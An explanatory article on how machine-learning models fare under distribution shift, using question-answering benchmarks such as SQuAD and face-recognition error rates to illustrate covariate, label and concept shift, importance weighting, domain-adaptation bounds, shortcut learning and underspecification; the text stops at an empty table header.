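# How machine-learning models perform on data and people unlike those they were trained on: question answering and face recognition

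## What does it mean for a model to work outside its training data?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. It usually stays accurate on new examples that resemble those it learned from, but its accuracy often falls on other kinds of examples, even when the task is nominally the same. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, which is any difference between the source distribution (the population of examples that supplied the training data) and the target distribution (the population on which people later use or test the model). Question answering and face recognition are convenient tasks for studying distribution shift because both have exactly defined scores and people apply both to material of many origins.

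### Training and held-out testing

Training starts from pairs (x, y), an input x and the right output y, which researchers call the label. The model f contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function l measures how bad the output f(x) is when the right answer is y, and the training algorithm keeps changing the parameters, a small batch of examples at a time, so that the average loss goes down. Developers care about a different average, though, the one over the whole population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online deep-learning textbook, gives the statisticians' names for the two:

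- empirical risk: the mean of l(f(x), y) over the n training examples
- risk: the expected value of l(f(x), y) over all examples from the distribution p(x, y)

A model's scores on its training data and on new data can differ widely. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced what became a standard question-answering dataset. The paper's own simple model scored 91.7% on the questions it had trained on, in large part because it had memorized them, and 51.0% on questions it had not trained on.

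Held-out testing guards against this. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly divided 536 Wikipedia articles into 80% for training, 10% for development (tuning and comparing versions of a model) and 10% for a final test. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) describes a version of the dataset with 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and a test set hidden from developers. Because the data was split by article, every test question is about an article that was not in the training set.

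A random split produces test examples that are new to the model but come from the same pool as the training examples. The held-out score fairly estimates the model's risk, or expected loss on new examples, only if training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, and a random split ensures that they are. In SQuAD, the test articles come from the same encyclopedia as the training articles, and crowdworkers wrote the questions for both under the same instructions. A high test score is therefore evidence of how a model will do on more questions of that sort, but not direct evidence of how it will do on questions a nurse might ask about a patient's notes.

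### Finding an answer in a passage

In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must mark the span of words in the passage that answers it. One SQuAD passage defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity". The model has no list of choices, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible spans.

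Two scores grade the choice. Exact match is 1 if the marked span equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the model marks "under gravity". Exact match is 0. For F1, one of the two marked words appears in the reference, so precision is 1/2; the one reference word appears in the marked span, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

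Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The dataset's score is the average over all questions.

People do not score 100% either. Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one crowdworker's answers against those of others and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough" (again an F1 of 0.67, since the metric ignores "the"). According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models overtook the human F1 baseline on SQuAD's own test set, by then 91.22, in September 2018.

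### Comparing faces

A face recognition system reduces a picture to one number in several steps. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes these steps for a surveillance image of about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and five landmark points on it. Software uses the landmarks to rotate and crop the face to a standard position, which leaves 12,544 pixels. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. To compare two faces, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings u and v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person have embeddings close together and photographs of different people have embeddings far apart.

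A face-recognition system is almost never used on the people in its training photographs, so in a proper held-out test, no person appears in both the training and test data. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses 70% of the identities in a dataset to fit mappings between different networks' embeddings, and the other 30% to test them. An unfamiliar face is still in-distribution if it comes from the same population as the training faces and was photographed in the same way.

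A face recognition system declares a match when a similarity score is at or above a set threshold. One-to-one verification compares two photographs, as when a gate checks a traveller against a passport. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a database of enrolled people, called the gallery. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, explains how to measure both.

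| Rate | What the tester runs | Share that the tester reports |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of two different people | Scores at or above the threshold |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of two photographs of one person | Scores below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people absent from the gallery | Searches that return anyone at or above the threshold |
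| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches for people in the gallery | Searches that return the right person at or above the threshold |

The miss rate is 100% minus TPIR. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and FPIR but also raises FNMR and lowers TPIR, so FMR means little without FNMR, or FPIR without TPIR. The threshold has no standard scale, because developers choose their own range of scores, and NIST warns against reading a score as the probability that two photographs match. Testers therefore fix one error rate and report the other. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, reports that the best face recognition systems have an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.01%. Measuring rates that low requires large test sets. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older benchmark, has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a system with an FMR of 0.01% would be expected to produce only 0.3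 false matches on it.

Search is harder than verification because every gallery entry is another chance of a false match. If the chances were independent and equal, a gallery of N people would give

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001% yields a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 9.5% with 10,000 people in the gallery. In real galleries, the chance of a false match varies with who is enrolled and how well the algorithm distinguishes people within their group.

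### Which part of the distribution changes

Write p for the source distribution and q for the target distribution. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, p(y) is how common each label is, p(y|x) is how likely a label is given the input, and p(x|y) is how likely an input is given the label. Researchers once used the terms for changes in these probabilities inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found published definitions of covariate shift that contradicted each other on whether p(y|x) stays fixed. This section uses the terms they proposed, except that it calls prior probability shift "label shift", which is now the common name.

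**Covariate shift** means that q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The inputs change, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. This happens when a question-answering model trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs is tested on news stories, such as those in *NewsQA* (2016), which has the same span-marking format. For faces, the change may come from how the photographs are taken. NIST distinguishes visa-like photographs, which an attendant takes with even exposure and a uniform pose, from border-crossing photographs, where pose, cropping and exposure vary. Lighting doesn't affect whether two pictures show the same person, but a network trained only on visa-like photographs may embed border-crossing photographs badly. The textbook chapter describes a starker case, in which a face detector did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups because no training picture had a face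 filling the frame.

**Label shift** means that q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). The labels change in frequency, but examples of each label look as they did before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with one measurement x that clusters around 1.5 in class 1 and around −1.5 in class 0, with variance 0.5 in both. When the classes are equally common, the best cutoff between them is x = 0. If class 1 rises to 80% of cases, the log-likelihood ratio is still 6x, but the new odds of four to one add ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The best cutoff is then where 6x + 1.39 = 0, or x ≈ −0.23, and a model that still uses 0 makes avoidable mistakes.

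In question answering, the label may be "no answer". SQuAD 2.0 added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original 100,000, so about a third of its questions have no answer. If a model trained on that mixture is used at a help desk where two thirds of the questions have no answer in the manual, this is label shift, provided that the answerable and unanswerable questions are each like those in training. In face verification, the label is "same person" or "different people". Suppose a system with an FMR of 0.01% and an FNMR of 1% makes a million comparisons. If half the comparisons are of the same person, it declares about 495,000 correct matches and 50 false ones. If only one comparison in 10,000 is of the same person, it declares about 99 correct matches and 100 false ones. FMR and FNMR are the same in both cases, because each is calculated from comparisons with only one of the labels,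 but nearly all the declared matches are correct in the first case and only about half are in the second.

**Concept shift** means that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x) while q(x) = p(x): the same input now has a different correct answer. In question answering, a change in the annotators' instructions can cause this. Rajpurkar and colleagues told their workers to highlight the smallest segment that answered the question. If another team had asked for the full phrase, the answer "monsoon trough" would be wrong under exact match for the same passage and question, and a model could lose many points even if it located every answer correctly. In face recognition, two photographs that look nearly identical very probably show one person if they come from the general population, but may well show two if they come from a gathering of twins. NIST (2022) tested how well algorithms distinguish a person from their twin,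 for both identical and fraternal twins. Look-alike pairs are also more common at such a gathering, so q(x) changes too and this is not a pure case of concept shift.

Few real shifts are purely of one kind. Covariate and label shift even coincide where the input fully determines the label, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference between them as subtle. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change at once, because they consider them rarer and too hard to solve. Such shifts are probably not rare in question answering, where moving to another dataset can change the passages, the style of question and the marking rules together. Some shifts are also impossible to detect without labels. If every cat were relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", with the pictures unchanged, no one could detect the change from unlabelled pictures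 alone. Expecting a model to work on new data therefore requires an assumption about what stays the same.

### A new domain, or a new mix of known groups

Shifts also differ in whether the target contains anything new. A domain is a kind of data with a common origin, such as news articles or passport photographs; a group is a part of a population that shares an attribute, such as an age band. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat both as components P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ of one large mixture:

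training data = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

test data = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₖPₖ

The weights in each line are shares that add up to 1. With a new domain, the test data comes from components that have no weight in the training data, as when a tumour detector trained at some hospitals is used at another. With a changed mix, the training data includes every component of the test data, but in different shares.

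A changed mix can move a score a long way by arithmetic alone. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on group A and 78% on group B. On a test set where 90% of the examples come from group A, it scores

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 78 = 96%

Then it goes to a place where group B makes up 60% of the examples:

0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 78 = 86%

Overall accuracy has fallen ten points, from 96% to 86%, although nothing about the model or either group has changed. If b is group B's share of the test set, overall accuracy is 98 − 20b, so anyone who knows the two group accuracies can predict the fall exactly. The 96% figure alone is not enough to do this. A single overall figure can also mislead a buyer. A rival model with 97% accuracy on group A and 75% on group B is worse on both, yet it scores 94.8% on the first test set, while the better model scores 86% on the second. The better model's worst-group accuracy is 78% on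 both test sets.

Gaps of this size do occur. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Deployed face systems also have unequal error rates across groups. The arithmetic can't be done for a new domain, because no one has yet measured the model's accuracy there. The two situations can overlap. A group that supplies only a handful of the training photographs is technically in the training data but nearly new in practice, and Koh and colleagues allow for such hybrids.

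The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes treat whether data changes over time, environment or group as largely separate from whether p(x), p(y) or p(y|x) changes. For example, if groups differ in how inputs relate to labels, and the input does not reveal the group, then a change in the mix of groups alters the overall p(y|x) even though p(y|x) stays constant within each group.

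### Out-of-distribution, compared with what?

An example is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Taken literally, this makes almost everything OOD, since no two collections of data are exactly alike. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal object that because the term is ambiguous, people can believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it on only one limited kind. They ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied. The term is no more specific in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an OOD test may involve new starting conditions, observations, dynamics or rewards.

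Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding when an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Some benchmarks count a picture as OOD because its label is "African bush elephant" and the training label was "African elephant". Long and colleagues instead measured how far each test image was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured content and style separately and sorted the images by both distances into an eight-by-eight grid. Most methods for flagging OOD images did far better when the content was distant than when it was near. The share of OOD examples matters as well as their distance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) models incoming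 data as a mixture in which a fraction α is OOD and the rest is in-distribution.

People's intuition about how far test data lies from training data is unreliable. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built over 700 tests by removing, for example, every compound of one chemical element from the training data and then testing models on those compounds. Models did well on most of them, even though such tests sound severe. In the models' input representations, most of the tests used data from regions that the training data covered well. The failures, with hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen among the worst, came mainly where the test data lay outside those regions.

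The same test data can also be OOD for one model and familiar to another. Drawings and sketches were OOD for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. Later models trained on hundreds of millions of web images handled them very well, but the web also contains many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) retrained models on only the natural photographs from a web-scale collection and found that a significant part of that success came from having examples of the test domain in the training data.

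Such a check requires access to the training data, which the companies behind many current models do not publish. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, estimates the overlap directly for open models. For closed models, it infers that data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when performance falls. This inference is weak because a model may also fail on difficult material that resembles its training data. The same scores also cannot be used to test whether OOD data cause the failures, because low scores are the reason the data were labelled OOD.

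## Why does performance fall when the data change?

Under covariate shift, a model can do worse even though the right answer to each input stays the same, partly because training minimizes the average loss on the source, and rare examples have little effect on that average. Take the two groups from the earlier example, with 90% of the source in group A and 10% in group B. Suppose an adjustment to the model lowers error by one percentage point on group A and raises it by eight on group B. Average source error falls by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 points, so training favours the adjustment. If group B makes up 60% of the target, the same adjustment raises target error by 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 points.

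### Weighting source examples to match the target

Developers who know how the mix has changed can correct for it. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each source example by a weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are again how common the input x is in the source and in the target. If an input is three times as common in the target, its loss counts three times. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, set out why this works. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss at input x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns an average over the target into an average over the source:

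target loss = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x) = source average of w(x) L(x)

The identity requires two conditions. First, p(y|x) must be the same in both distributions, or L(x) would differ between them. Second, the source probability p(x) must be above zero wherever the target probability q(x) is, or the formula would divide by zero.

In the group example, the target is 40% group A and 60% group B, so each source example from group A gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and each from group B gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. Out of 1,000 source examples, the model gets 18 of the 900 in group A wrong and 22 of the 100 in group B. The weighted count of errors is 18 × 0.44 + 22 × 6 ≈ 140, which gives a target error rate of 14% without using any target labels.

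The estimate is right on average but noisier than a sample of 1,000 suggests, because 100 examples now carry 60% of the weight. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 265

The 1,000 source examples are worth roughly as much as 265 target examples. This is a rule of thumb because the formula accounts for the weights but not for how the losses vary.

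Maia Polo and Vicente write the effective sample size as a fraction, here 0.265, and show that a known bound on the error of the weighted estimate gets worse as the fraction shrinks. They also show that, in the limit of large samples, describing the inputs in more detail never raises the fraction. For independent features, the fractions multiply. If two independent features each shift as much as the group mix, 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 70. With five such features, it is 1.3. A photograph or a paragraph has far more than five features, so Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the inputs to a few relevant ones before weighting. Another remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies this by showing that the average squared weight limits how variable the weighted loss can be.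 However, the average computed with capped weights no longer equals the target loss.

Importance weighting also does less for the training of neural networks than the identity suggests. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tried weight ratios between classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared with enough further training. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported matching results from similar experiments on artificial data and small photographs. The effect probably fades because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves little loss to weight. Importance weighting is therefore more dependable for estimating how a finished network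 will do on the target data than for training a better one.

### Parts of the target that the source does not cover

Suppose a third group, C, makes up 20% of the target and none of the source, while groups A and B make up 30% and 50% of the target. Groups A and B then contribute 0.3 × 98 + 0.5 × 78 = 68.4 points to overall accuracy. Group C could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so overall accuracy is between 68.4% and 88.4%. Reweighting the source examples cannot narrow that range.

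*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof that no training method can guarantee good performance on inputs the source data do not cover. The proof uses two possible worlds with the same inputs and two possible labels. The labels agree wherever the source has examples and are opposite everywhere else. Because the source data are identical in both worlds, a training method returns the same model in both. Wherever that model is right about an uncovered input in one world, it is wrong in the other, so in at least one world it gets at least half of the uncovered region wrong. Unlabelled target examples do not help, because they are also identical in both worlds.

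A model can still succeed in a region its training data did not cover if what it learned elsewhere happens to hold there. The proof shows only that success there cannot be guaranteed. Training on very broad data leaves fewer regions uncovered, but outsiders often cannot check which ones remain.

### A ceiling on target error

Even with full coverage, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is hard to estimate for images and text, and p(y|x) may change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a ceiling on target error that requires neither the ratio nor a fixed p(y|x). It applies to tasks with two labels, such as "same person" and "different people", and to models from a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers:

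target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

- **Source error** is the model's error rate on the source distribution.
- **d**, the HΔH-divergence, measures how different the two sets of inputs look to models in H. Take any two models in H, and find how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and how often on target inputs. d is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models.
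- **λ** is the error of the best joint model, h*. Of all the models in H, h* has the lowest sum of source error and target error, and λ is that sum.

Suppose the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.15 and λ is 0.04, because h* has an error of 0.01 on the source and 0.03 on the target. The proof then runs as follows:

1. On the source, the model is wrong on 5% of inputs and h* on 1%, so the two disagree on at most 6%.
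2. Their rate of disagreement can rise by at most 15 points between source and target, so on the target they disagree on at most 21%.
3. h* is wrong on 3% of target inputs, so the model is wrong on at most 24%.

This matches the formula: 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.24.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier misclassifies a share e₁ of the source inputs and a share e₂ of the target inputs, the estimate is 2 × (1 − e₁ − e₂), which is 0 for random guessing and 2 for perfect separation. The divergence of 0.30 in the example corresponds to error shares that add up to 0.85, so even the best classifier could barely tell the two sets apart.

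The ceiling is often far above the true error, which in this example could still be 5% or less. One reason is that d depends on the worst pair of models in H, even if no one would ever train them. Large networks can disagree in almost any pattern, so their d can approach 2, which raises the ceiling to 100% and makes it useless. The divergence d also includes differences irrelevant to the task. For example, a classifier might separate visa-like photographs from border-crossing photographs by their backgrounds alone, even if the face recognition model ignores backgrounds.

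Estimating d from a finite sample raises the ceiling further, because the full theorem adds a term that depends on the number of unlabelled examples and on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. A small linear classifier with 1,000 weights has a VC dimension of 1,000. With a million unlabelled examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the extra term for this classifier is still about 0.68.

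The last term, λ, cannot be checked without target labels because it includes the error of h* on the target. Suppose the "cat" and "dog" labels were swapped in the target alone. Source error and divergence would not change, but each target error e would become 1 − e. With the numbers above, every model's target error was at most 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 above its source error before the swap. After the swap, every model's two errors would add up to at least 0.81, so λ would rise from 0.04 to at least 0.81.

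λ can be large even if p(y|x) is fixed and the inputs look almost the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points on a line. Source points and target points alternate, every source point has the label 0 and every target point has the label 1. No point changes its label, so p(y|x) is fixed. Each model in H assigns the label 1 to everything below some cutoff and 0 to everything above it. With 100 points of each kind, half the divergence is 0.01, but λ is 0.99. A model that labels every point 0 has no source error and is wrong on the whole target.

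In this example, the source distribution does not cover the target distribution, but the paper explains that giving every point a tiny probability under both would fix this without changing the outcome. The paper also shows that reweighting a source sample to resemble the target inputs can make a model worse. For some pairs of tasks, the available data look the same, but reweighting greatly improves the model on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

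### Shortcuts

A large λ means that no model in the class performs well on both distributions. Often such a model exists, but training produces a different one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many of these failures to shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data, and in held-out data of the same kind, but not in general.

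One of their cases is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was there. For example, suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of patients at the first and 10% at the second have pneumonia. A model that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from the first hospital and "healthy" for every scan from the second is right 85% of the time. At a third hospital with a different token, this rule is useless.

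Random held-out testing can't expose a shortcut like this, because the held-out scans carry the same tokens. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features distinguished the stars from the moons: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Any of the three would also work on held-out images of the same kind. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated shape.

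A network can learn a shortcut simply because it gives a lower training loss. Zhao describes inputs with a core cue, whose relation to the label never changes, and a spurious cue, whose relation does. Suppose a network can detect the core cue well enough to be right 90% of the time, while the spurious cue agrees with the label in 95% of source examples. If the network can use only one cue, it does best on the source data by using the spurious one. But if that cue agrees with the label in only half of the target examples, accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. With the core cue, it would have stayed at 90%.

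More data of the same kind does not stop a model from relying on a spurious cue, because the cue is just as predictive in the larger dataset. Data in which the cue's reliability varies can help, and some training methods compare several sources to find cues that stay reliable across them. Shortcuts occur in text as well as images. For example, a question-answering model may choose whatever text is closest to words from the question.

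### Equal scores, different models

In the example with two cues, the shortcut performs better than the intended rule on the source data, so any method that only minimizes source loss will choose it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and argues that many failures are instead caused by underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out source data. If those models behave differently on the target, nothing in the procedure favours the one that works there, and the choice depends on details such as the random numbers that set the network's starting parameters.

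Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early cases equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 4.5% with the second.

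To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random choices. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also started with BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of it on ImageNet. They tested every copy on ordinary held-out images, on artificially degraded versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

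| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on held-out images, but the standard deviation of their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. A copy's held-out score did not reliably predict its score on the degraded images, so a developer who picked the copy with the best held-out score would not have picked the most robust one.

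Pixelation lowered the average score of the 50 ResNet-50 copies by 56 points, while the standard deviation among copies was 2.4 points. Most of the fall was therefore common to all the copies, and only a small part depended on the random choices. Underspecification may be greater than this test shows. D'Amour and colleagues consider the test conservative, because retraining with new random numbers samples only some of the models that fit the data equally well.

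The same pattern appeared in other fields:

- **Eye disease.** Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.
- **Language.** The researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed widely in how far they associated professions with men or women: the correlation between those associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.
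- **Genetics.** The team built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from British people's genes. Each predictor used a different selection from sets of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All performed similarly on other British people but varied far more on non-British people, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

The genetic predictors were underspecified even though they were simple linear models, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. They also show that underspecification can affect one population and not another.

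### Where transformers stop generalizing

Researchers have recently looked for these limits in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, standard transformers could fit their training distribution but often failed on variations of the same rules or on much longer inputs.

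New combinations of familiar parts make a particularly clean test because the researcher knows exactly what the training data covered. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to six-letter strings. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and picking the most frequent letter. After training, the models were 90–100% accurate on new strings when they had trained on the sequence of functions. The researchers then tested them on new sequences of the same functions.

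Some of the models were trained only on final outputs, and their success on new sequences came largely from those that had the same overall effect as a training sequence. For example, if a string's most frequent letter is a vowel, picking that letter and then keeping only vowels gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. When Pruthi and colleagues removed all sequences equivalent to a training sequence from the test, accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

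They also varied how often each function appeared in each position and how often each pair of functions appeared side by side. Accuracy fell as these frequencies differed more between training and test, even for models also trained on the intermediate results. A test sequence can be new while its overall function is familiar from training, and a benchmark that mixes such sequences with ones whose overall function is also new will overstate how well models generalize.

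Such failures need not come from limits of the transformer design. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained a model similar to GPT-2, an early language model, on artificial facts that can be chained. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training data included all the individual facts, but chains built from only 95% of them. Accuracy on chains built from the remaining 5% stayed near zero.

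Venuto and Venuto then added a second copy of every fact to the training data, placed where the second fact of a chain normally appears. With no new chains and no other changes, the model eventually answered all the held-out chains correctly. Moving only the 5% was not enough, nor was moving all the facts while removing the chains from training. The facts that appeared in chains and those that did not had to share a format. This is good evidence that the training data caused the original failure, at least for two-step chains of artificial facts in a small model.

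In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of models as their inputs moved away from the training distribution. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They first tested a small language model trained only on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in one of the model's middle layers.

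Typos also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. When 5% of the words in each question had typos, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.01%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model that reasons before it answers, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. Suresh and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern on a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models may have memorized.

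In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell, but that alone does not show that the extra features caused the errors. A further experiment used Spoken-SQuAD, a set of error-containing software transcripts of spoken SQuAD passages. Llama's exact match score was 59.97% with the original passages and 49.45% with the transcripts. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that its internal features on the transcripts resembled those on the originals. Its score rose to 58.33% on the transcripts and 67.88% on the originals. The gap narrowed only from 10.52 points to 9.55, so the fine-tuning mostly made the model better at the task in general and removed little of the loss caused by the shift.

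## Do question-answering models trained on one dataset work on another?

Question-answering models trained on one dataset only partly work on another. When researchers tested this between 2019 and 2022, scores nearly always fell, sometimes by a few points and sometimes by most of their original value. The models were of the BERT and T5 generation. Developers first trained a network on large amounts of unlabelled text, for example by having it fill in missing words, and then fine-tuned it on thousands of questions with marked answers. The scores therefore do not describe current large language models, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers knew exactly which questions each model had trained on.

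### From SQuAD to four other datasets

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, wanted to know whether models that do well on SQuAD have learned the task or just the dataset. They fine-tuned BERT and an older kind of network, ELMo, on SQuAD and then tested both on four other datasets without further training. In all four, the answer is a span of the given text:

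- **TriviaQA** has quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts, which the dataset's creators later matched with web documents.
- **QuAC** has questions from a dialogue in which a student asks a teacher about a Wikipedia article.
- **QA-SRL** has questions about the parts of a single sentence, such as who did what.
- **QA-ZRE** has questions built from templates, such as "Where was x educated at?"

The team also trained each network on all these datasets together, plus two more for a different language task. The table gives F1 scores for both kinds of training.

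| Test dataset | BERT, SQuAD only | BERT, all datasets | ELMo, SQuAD only | ELMo, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 | 32.9 | 57.1 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 54.3 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 | 60.2 | 88.5 |

BERT's F1 was 30 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, and adding QuAC to its training data raised its QuAC score by only 4 points. Most of the gap is therefore probably because QuAC is hard for BERT, whatever its training data. But adding TriviaQA and QA-ZRE to the training data raised BERT's scores on them by 37 and 33 points, so its low scores on those datasets were mainly because what it had learned from other data did not carry over. The TriviaQA figures are less precise than the others because they come from only 300 questions.

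Training on one dataset after another did not produce a general model either. When Yogatama and colleagues trained their SQuAD models further on TriviaQA, the models' SQuAD scores dropped rapidly. Mixing the datasets throughout training prevented the drop, but this requires having every dataset at the start or retraining whenever a new one arrives.

### Reading a matrix of scores

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets and tested each of the five models on all five. They kept unanswerable questions, which Yogatama and colleagues had removed, and used SQuAD 2.0. Here are nine of their 25 F1 scores:

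| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
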